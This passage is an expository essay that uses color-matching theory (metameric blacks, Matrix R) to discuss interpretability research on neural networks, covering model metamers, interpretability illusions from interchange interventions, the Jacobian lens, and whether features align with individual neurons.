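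We can recombine the sensors without changing any of this. For example, we could replace them with the first sensor, the first minus the second, and the first plus the third, whose weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The new sensors give 4, 0 and 8 for both lights, and they miss the same direction as before.

### Wyszecki's black and Matrix R

Günter Wyszecki proposed that every light is the sum of two parts. One part determines the light's color, and the other, the *metameric black*, would produce no cone response on its own. No lamp can emit a metameric black alone, because it would need negative energy at some wavelengths to cancel the positive energy at others.

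Cohen and Kappauf later turned this idea into a formula, which Sharma and Trussell present in matrix form. The formula uses a matrix now known as *Matrix R*:

*R* = *S*(*S*ᵀ*S*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ

Multiplying a light by *R* gives its visible part, or *fundamental metamer*, and subtracting that from the light leaves the black. For the four-band eye, the rows of *R* are (3, 1, −1, 1), (1, 3, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 3), all divided by 4. The first row applied to (3, 1, 3, 1) gives (9 + 1 − 3 + 1)/4 = 2, and the other rows also give 2. The visible part is therefore (2, 2, 2, 2) and the black is (1, −1, 1, −1). The light (2, 2, 2, 2) has no black part.

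*R* is the same for all of one observer's matching functions, whatever the primaries. Changing the primaries replaces *S* with *SM* for some invertible matrix *M*, and the formula becomes *SM*(*M*ᵀ*S*ᵀ*SM*)⁻¹*M*ᵀ*S*ᵀ, in which every *M* cancels. *R* therefore determines a three-dimensional subspace exactly, but it cannot be used to find the cones, because any three independent directions in that subspace give the same *R*.

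The split is useful when we have only a camera's three readings. *Matrix-R Theory* explains that we can calculate the fundamental metamer from the readings and the camera's sensitivities, while the black remains uncertain. If an algorithm estimates the full spectrum, we can keep its estimate of the black and replace its fundamental metamer with the calculated one. This cannot make the estimate worse, because the two parts are perpendicular and removing the error in one leaves the error in the other unchanged.

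Matrix R depends on how we scale the wavelengths. Suppose we record the fourth band in units half as large, so that its numbers double. The same lights still match, but different directions are now perpendicular. If we calculate the visible part of (3, 1, 3, 1) in these units and convert it back, we get about (2.86, 1.14, 2.86, 1.14) instead of (2, 2, 2, 2). Counting photons instead of measuring energy has the same kind of effect on real spectra. Matches determine which lights belong in the same group, but to pick one member of each group as the visible part, we also need a rule for which directions are perpendicular. Researchers need the same kind of rule to split an activation vector into the part that a readout uses and a perpendicular remainder.

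### A match under one lamp can fail under another

Two fabrics that match in a shop may look different outdoors. In the four-band world, suppose one fabric reflects half the light in every band, and another reflects 75, 25, 75 and 25 percent. Under a lamp with 4 units in each band, they send (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 3, 1) to the eye, and they match. Under a lamp with 8 units in the first band and 4 in each of the others, they send (4, 2, 2, 2) and (6, 1, 3, 1). The first sensor now responds with 6 to the first fabric and 7 to the second, so they no longer match.

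The sensors are the same in both cases, but the lamp changes how much each band of a fabric's reflectance contributes to their responses, which changes the null space. A direction is therefore invisible only to a particular readout under particular conditions. In a language model, a direction that has no effect on the next word may still affect a word ten positions later.

### Metamers of trained networks

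A layer of a neural network also has metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated such images and showed them to people. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural image, then started a second image from random noise and, keeping the network fixed, adjusted the image's pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations.

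Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original image much more closely than the activations of random pairs of natural images match each other, on three measures, and if the network put both images in the same category. In a feedforward network, a difference lost at one layer cannot reappear, so every later layer matches as well.

Participants chose one of 16 categories for each image. They were not asked whether the two images looked identical, because human vision serves many purposes and people might notice differences that are irrelevant to recognizing objects. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognize objects, people should still be able to name what is in a metamer.

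Participants mostly could not recognize the metamers. Feather and colleagues tested five standard vision networks with 22 participants, and five networks trained on larger datasets with 21. Metamers from early layers were often recognizable, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6 percent) at the last ones. Many late metamers looked like noise, and the participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The same thing happened with two networks trained to recognize speech, where 20 participants had to pick the right word out of 793. Poor matching cannot explain these failures, since the activations of metamers and originals usually had correlations close to 1.

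Changes to the networks' training or architecture made the metamers more recognizable. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs and reports that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, helped most. Even so, no network closed the gap.

Many metamers also failed to carry over from one network to another. How well people recognized a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognized them, so each network seems to have some invariances that its task did not require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its metamers from late layers of single networks were still unrecognizable, but switching between several networks every few steps of the optimization could produce natural-looking images, because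 an image that must match several networks at once cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Unlike the cone matrix, which has the same null space for all lights, a nonlinear network may ignore a change to one image and respond to the same change in another. We therefore cannot subtract a fixed "black" from every picture.

Like color matches, these experiments don't help us choose a basis, because an invertible transformation of a layer's activations doesn't change its metamers. They do limit how similar two networks can be. If an invertible map, however complicated, converted one layer's activations into another's for every input, the two layers would have the same metamers. Metamers made for one network fail in another, so no such map exists between them for all inputs. One could still exist for natural images, because the metamers that separate the networks mostly look like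 noise.

### How an intervention can succeed through unused directions

Metamers are different inputs that produce the same activations in a layer. A layer's activations can also vary in ways that have no effect on later layers, and this creates a problem for the interchange interventions researchers use to show that a direction is causally privileged.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The network outputs the verb "are" if the second coordinate is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the network correctly continues both with "is".

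Now a researcher tests the direction halfway between the two axes. The sentences differ by √2 along this direction, so copying the value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), which produces "are". Copying the value from the "man" sentence into the "woman" sentence gives (0, −1.5), which produces "is". Both results fit the hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, but the network has no such rule. The verb changes because the intervention turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second.

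Makelov and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2023 and called it an *interpretability illusion*. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this illusion involves two directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later computation. The other is *dormant*, meaning it would change the output but ordinary inputs never activate it. Intervening on a mixture of the two activates the dormant direction with information that the network was not using.

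Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention involving the null space isn't necessarily wrong, because a genuine representation doesn't have to be perpendicular to everything later layers ignore. In the four-band eye, for example, a light in the first band alone, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a black part of (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), but it is an ordinary light and a real cause of the first sensor's response. A component in the null space is therefore a reason to check an intervention further, but it doesn't prove that the result is an illusion.

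### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem can arise without a null space or a dormant direction. The agreement example above is a small version of theirs. They use the term *parasite feature* for a combination of a direction that separates the inputs and a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions can be active in normal use, but the connection between them is spurious.

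They also proved when an invertible linear map can create such a connection. One direction must put the two classes of input on opposite sides of zero, at least a distance *δ*ᵈ away from it. Another must control the output once its value passes a threshold *δ*ˢ in either direction. The classes also have to be compact enough:

gap / spread > (max + *δ*ˢ) / (2*δ*ᵈ)

Here, the gap is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, the spread is the largest difference within one class along the separating direction, and the maximum is the largest size of any activation along the steering direction. The map must amplify the difference between classes enough to push the output across its threshold, and the condition keeps the smaller differences within a class from doing the same. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

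Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in trained models. They allowed a rotation of the activation vector followed by an invertible linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, this was enough to make the gender of a subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so this example wouldn't mislead anyone.

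Their second example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the last digits and carries a one. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods lists the carried one as a variable that the model might compute. The search found a direction that seemed to represent this variable. If it did, copying the "no carry" value into the problem 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind had a strong effect.

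To see how the effect worked, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. When they ran the same procedure on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 ± 0.13 percent, so the drop was slightly larger than chance but much too small for dimensions the model needs in order to carry. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

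More flexible maps make the problem worse. Sutter and coauthors showed in 2025 that arbitrary nonlinear maps can make any network match any algorithm. A successful interchange is therefore necessary but not sufficient for causal privilege. A researcher should also check whether removing the direction harms the behavior, and whether the separating and steering directions coincide when nobody intervenes.

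### Directions named by the model's own vocabulary

We can ask which words an activation makes a model more likely to output, instead of proposing a variable and searching for it. The standard tool for this is the *logit lens*. A language model's *unembedding matrix* converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

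Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate what those layers do. They use the *Jacobian*, a matrix that records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when we slightly change each number in an earlier one. For each layer ℓ, they average this matrix over 1,000 text prompts, over each position *t* in a prompt, and over the positions *t*′ from *t* onward:

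*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*)

If *W* is the unembedding matrix, the rows of *WJ*ℓ are the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) vectors, one for each token. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a tiny change most raises the score for "spider", now or later in the text, on average across contexts. Averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention spiders from effects specific to one prompt.

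The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream. When they do, this readout has no metameric blacks in the sense used for cones, and many different combinations of J-lens vectors produce any given activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues use a sparsity rule to define a smaller set, the *J-space*. It contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. If the rule allowed only one direction at a time, the J-space for the earlier dictionary of east, north and northeast would be three rays in the plane.

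At any one time, about 25 J-lens vectors are active in the middle layers. Together they explain at most 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The part of an activation outside the J-space is what remains after a sparse approximation, so it depends on how many vectors we allow in the approximation. It is not a null space, and changing it can still change the output.

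### What changes when the J-space changes

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time.

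To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, they derived directions for the middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance of these directions lay in the J-space. Swapping the part in the J-space redirected the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed during the second swap, its success rate fell to 6 percent, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space.

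Some of the J-space's advantage follows from its definition, because J-lens vectors are the directions with a large average effect on output words. The questions with a middle step are a better test than asking the model to name what it has in mind, because the word swapped in is not the word the model outputs. The "ant" vector could still have contained a bit of "6", but Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this.

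They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, judgments of grammar and sentiment, and finding answers in a text. On translation, summarizing and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

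A readable direction can affect only some of the tasks in which it appears. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens on every task. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

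The J-space also bears on the claim that only rotation-invariant facts matter. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, that copy J-lens vectors strongly and without scrambling them. They then repeated the search after applying one random rotation to all the vectors. The best heads for the original vectors did much better than the best heads for the rotated ones. The model's weights therefore act differently on these directions than on an equivalent rotated set, which contradicts the strong version of the claim.

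### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, invited an outside review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, with a lens averaged over 25 prompts. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model said it had in mind, and the bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is weaker or because the replication contains mistakes.

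On questions with a middle step, swapping the answer's vector always worked better than swapping the middle step's. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related. The Qwen result could therefore have the explanation that the Claude experiments provided evidence against. The reviewer nevertheless concludes that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives a useful but imperfect view of it.

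So far, the evidence for the J-lens's advantage comes from large models. An independent test on GPT-2, a family of much smaller and older models, had a negative result. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and fitting it on more text didn't help. This is weak evidence against the main claim, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find intermediate concepts, which the test did not measure, and they also found it to be the worst of three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. But the J-lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging over later positions should have helped.

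### Why a readable vocabulary isn't a basis

Each J-lens vector is named after a token that happens to be in the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". They can build directions for whole words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word, but someone has to choose the words beforehand.

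Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. In the replication, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for example after a line that could have been either prose or a song. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to notice puns and rhymes. The finding is preliminary, but it shows how the vocabulary limits what a researcher can read. An English-language model might represent the same thing without having a token for it.

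The J-lens's vectors depend on the vocabulary, so using them resembles choosing primaries more than discovering the cones. A different vocabulary would give different vectors, and we would have no reason to call either set the model's own. The J-lens also uses each vector both as weights for reading and as a direction for steering, although the two generally differ when the axes aren't perpendicular. Swaps correct for the overlap between the two vectors being swapped, but not for their overlap with the vectors for the rest of the vocabulary.

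The larger gap is that most of the activation's variance lies outside the J-space, as do most of the features found by sparse autoencoders, including many that track grammar and other bookkeeping. When Claude wraps lines of text at a fixed width, it has to keep track of their length, but no numbers appear in the lens until someone asks for the count. A person reading only the J-space would miss information the model was using to write the text. The lens also produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the method fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

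Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the residual stream relative to the vocabulary direction of the predicted next token. In 18 models, this direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the directions along which activations varied most between prompts. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so these angles are less striking than they sound. Guda's interventions are more informative, because they showed that generating text still requires the thousands of dimensions that vary least and have little direct effect on the next token. These results come from one author, who also designed the prompts, and they were measured relative to a single direction that changes with the predicted token, not a basis.

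## Whether features line up with individual neurons

The J-lens takes its directions from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which people chose, while neurons are more plausibly part of the network's own structure. People who interpret networks neuron by neuron rely on a three-step argument. First, a function that acts on each coordinate separately makes the neuron axes different from other directions. Second, because of this difference, training gives each important property of the input its own neuron. Third, single neurons should therefore be readable. The first step can be shown mathematically. The other two are claims about what training produces, and they hold mainly for some neurons, in some layers, when those neurons are strongly active.

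### What ReLU does to the axes

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If we rotate the vector (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, the result depends on whether we do it before or after ReLU:

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
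| ReLU, then rotate | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The next layer cannot correct for this with a different weight matrix. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, 0) into (1, 0). If we rotate the two vectors first, ReLU gives (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and no matrix can turn (1, 0) into both.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which coordinate changes made before an activation function can be corrected after it. For an activation function σ, these are the invertible matrices *A* for which some matrix *B* satisfies σ(*A***x**) = *B*σ(**x**) for all **x**. For ReLU, *A* can only reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers. For example, if we triple the first coordinate of (1, −1) and then swap the two, we get (−1, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3). If we apply ReLU first, we get (1, 0), and tripling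 and swapping again gives (0, 3). For the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, *A* can only reorder the coordinates. In a layer without an activation function, *A* can be any invertible matrix.

They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the later layers. The network lost clearly less accuracy after a permitted change than after a random rotation. ReLU therefore fixes the directions of the axes but not the units along them, as the biological evidence did for the cones.

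A designer can also remove the special axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes functions that change a vector's length and keep its direction:

*f*(**x**) = σ(‖**x**‖) **x** / ‖**x**‖

With tanh as σ, *f* shrinks the vector (1, −1) from length 1.41 to 0.89, giving (0.63, −0.63). Rotating this by 45 degrees gives (0.89, 0), and so does rotating first and then applying *f*. The order makes no difference for any vector or rotation, so a layer of this kind has no neurons in the sense used here.

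Bird uses this freedom to simplify networks. Any square weight matrix can be written as a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. With isotropic activation functions, the neighboring layers can absorb both rotations, which leaves the middle layer with one weight per coordinate. Doing this to every other layer of a deep, wide network removes almost half of its weights without changing what it computes. The simplified layer's axes come from its learned weights, not the activation function, so a network can have useful coordinates even if its architecture favors none.

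### Why training might use the axes

One reason to expect training to put features on the neuron axes is that ReLU activations, like the firing rates of brain cells, cannot go below zero. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) explains that this constraint breaks the symmetry between rotated codes, and that a code with one variable per neuron then needs the least activity.

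Suppose two neurons have to carry two independent quantities, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, the sum of their squared activities averages 0.67. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the neurons carry (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. The first ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so we have to add 0.71 to keep it from going negative. This raises the average to 1.17, so the rotated code needs 75 percent more squared activity to carry the same information.

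*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) develops this explanation for selective cells in the brain. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which the most efficient code in a simple linear model gives each neuron at most one variable. These conditions depend on how the variables are distributed. The paper also notes that both constraints have counterparts in machine learning. ReLU keeps activations from going negative, and weight decay favors efficiency by penalizing large weights.

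Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved a version of this result for networks that learn to classify. They assume that the data come from hidden variables that are never negative and usually small, that neuron activations are non-negative and have a fixed variance, and that the network uses as little activity as possible. If there are exactly as many neurons as variables, each neuron carries one variable, though the variables may be in any order and scaled by positive factors. ReLU allows the same reordering and rescaling. In simulations, every network recovered the variables as linear mixtures, but only ReLU networks trained on sparse data put each variable on its own neuron, and they took a long time to do so.

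The argument's weak point is its assumption that there are as many neurons as variables. With more neurons than variables, the general result guarantees only a linear mixture of the variables. With fewer neurons, the best code is usually nonlinear. In a simulation with eight variables, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever it had fewer than eight outputs, and the advantage disappeared at eight. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we don't know whether it meets this condition, and there are reasons to think it doesn't.

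*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) gives more direct evidence that activation functions shape what a network learns. It compares networks whose activation functions act on each coordinate separately with networks whose activation functions are isotropic, meaning they treat all directions alike. During training, representations in the first kind gathered into dense clusters along the axes or along the diagonals between them, while those in the second kind stayed more continuous and had no preferred direction. The effect appeared even in a layer before any activation function. But in one comparison all the clusters lay on the diagonals, where several neurons are active together, so training can respond to the axes without giving each neuron its own feature.

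### Why two tests of readability disagreed

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions. They used images the network had not trained on and picked those whose activation vectors extended furthest along a neuron's axis or a random direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke near the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an image classifier, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons were no better than a random basis for studying what a layer represents, though they judged the images by eye, without a numerical score.

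Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a measurement. They assembled images labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, materials and colors, with most labels applied pixel by pixel. They studied convolutional layers, in which a neuron repeats its computation at every location of an image. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 percent of locations, and compared the areas above the threshold with the areas showing each concept. The score is their overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

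A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since a neuron and a concept that each cover 100 pixels need to share only eight. Even so, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels that people had written.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found a significant drop in two networks and showed that single neurons matched most concepts better than the best directions from a random rotation.

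Both results could be right, because they concern different parts of a neuron's range. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and another to cars, each reaching 10 for its best images. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the best cats score 8 and the best cars score 6. The top ten images may all be cats, so a person would call this a cat direction, but the images scoring above 5 include cars too. A score that covers many more locations is therefore more likely to reveal the mixture than a handful of extreme images. Bau and colleagues also counted each concept only once, so a hundred directions that all favor cats would add one concept to the total.

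The choice of layer may also have mattered. Szegedy and colleagues were mainly interested in high-level units, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image optimized to excite one such neuron combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. If the neurons are already this mixed, rotating the basis would reduce readability less.

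If neurons are readable because of the activation function, they should be no more readable than other directions in layers without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU at the outputs they measured, rotation made the coordinates less readable. In a version without that ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number of readable coordinates.

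This is the best evidence that the activation function causes the neurons' advantage. However, the two networks without the function had far fewer readable coordinates in every basis. Their features may lie in directions that match neither the original axes nor those of a random rotation. All these experiments compare neurons only with random directions, so they don't show that neurons are the best directions available.

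### More features than neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes superposition as the usual explanation for this. Here is a case with three features and two neurons that never go negative:

| Features in the input | Neurons (h₁, h₂) | Fur: ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | Wheels: ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | Handwriting: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
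|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Handwriting | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer identifies each feature correctly when it occurs alone, although both neurons are polysemantic. When fur and wheels occur together, it mistakenly detects handwriting. This error does little harm if fur and wheels rarely occur together. ReLU sets the unwanted values to zero. Without it, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out, it would be hard to see how overlapping features could avoid interfering with each other.

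If networks store more features than they have neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, or its own axis in any rotated basis. But this doesn't limit how many neurons a particular task needs. Most features are absent from any given input, so the computation for one sentence could use only a few neurons, even if each of them also serves other purposes.

### Language-model circuits made of neurons

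Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this possibility on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP reads the residual stream, expands it into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to the list one coordinate at a time, and multiplies the result by another matrix to write back to the stream. Arora and colleagues treated each entry in the longer list as a neuron. Previous work had used the MLP's final output as the baseline, but no function acts on that output one coordinate at a time.

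A *circuit* is a small part of a network responsible for some behavior. The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to evaluate the result. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also removed the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

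The ranking method mattered. The older method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the slope of the model's output along the way. It is slow and can be noisy. The newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass through the model. It simplifies the calculation by freezing parts of the nonlinear operations at their values for the current sentence, then multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the neuron's effect on the output. Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP gives each half the credit, because giving each full credit would count the product twice. Arora and colleagues used the simplified calculation only for ranking and evaluated every circuit in the original model.

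Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. MLP neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. So part of the earlier case against neurons came from choosing the wrong coordinates and ranking them badly.

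The factor of 100 is an imperfect measure of how special the axes are, because each layer of Llama has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. Repeating the search on randomly rotated MLP activations would be a cleaner test. The figure of 200 also understates the circuits' complexity. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80 percent of the effect.

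They then asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the answer. With "Texas" suppressed, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. Some neurons are therefore both readable and causally important, but these 23 were hand-picked, so the other 234 may be less clear.

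Some neurons' automatic descriptions did not reveal their causal role in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One neuron's influence on the answer distinguished sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 where 0.5 is chance, but its description mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron's influence tracked sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents.

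### Whether the same neurons recur

Even if each sentence has a compact circuit, the neurons in it may differ from one sentence to the next. Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores as the circuit. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up only about 4 percent of an example's circuit.

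Removing a task's few recurring neurons still lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's set. The low overlap between examples is unsurprising for a task like addition, because a neuron for sums ending in 1 need not appear when the answer ends in 7. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons, so the low overlap is not specific to the neuron basis.

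A more serious problem is that the circuits depend on the ranking method. When Li and Subramani compared RelP with a form of integrated gradients on the same task, the two circuits shared only 16 percent of their combined neurons. At least one of the methods must be missing relevant neurons or including irrelevant ones, so we should be careful about calling either result *the* circuit.

### Where neurons are readable

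In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for individual neurons inside transcoders, which researchers had introduced to replace them. A *transcoder* is a learned substitute for an MLP layer that is wider than the original but uses only a few units at a time. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many units were near copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions.

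In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such copies made up 6 percent of the units in the smallest model and 37 percent in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all unit activations. Early layers had hardly any. The copies also carried out most of the computation in some cases where researchers already knew what the model was computing. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies that matched a known group of arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

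An earlier comparison was much less favorable to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that the activations of 82 percent of the SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet did not correlate above 0.3 with those of any neuron. In random samples, neurons were also clearly harder to interpret than features. However, those features came from the residual stream rather than a single MLP layer, so we would expect fewer of them to match a neuron.

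The two studies also looked at different parts of the neurons' activation range. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units. When they drew examples from the full range, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. This is the same pattern as with the cats and cars. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features, because neurons in these models can have both. For example, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama that activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on certain Russian nouns and pronouns.

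Even a neuron's strongest activations often fail to pick out a narrow concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder unit contained the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. Yet the same neurons' activations separated texts with the phrase from texts without it very well, so they carried information about the phrase even though no neuron was dedicated to it.

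When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons became active in one layer, none of them specific to red. Transcoder units that combined two to four neurons did isolate red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that recombining neurons can reveal real features, but they are not sure that the model itself uses them.

### Cone axes and the colors people see

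The eye has no cone dedicated to red either. L cones absorb yellow-green light best, and a light tends to look reddish when it excites them much more than it excites M cones. The cone axes are still special for the same kind of reason as neuron axes. Von Kries proposed a separate gain for each cone type, which multiplies L, M and S by positive numbers. ReLU permits exactly these coordinate changes, along with reordering the axes.

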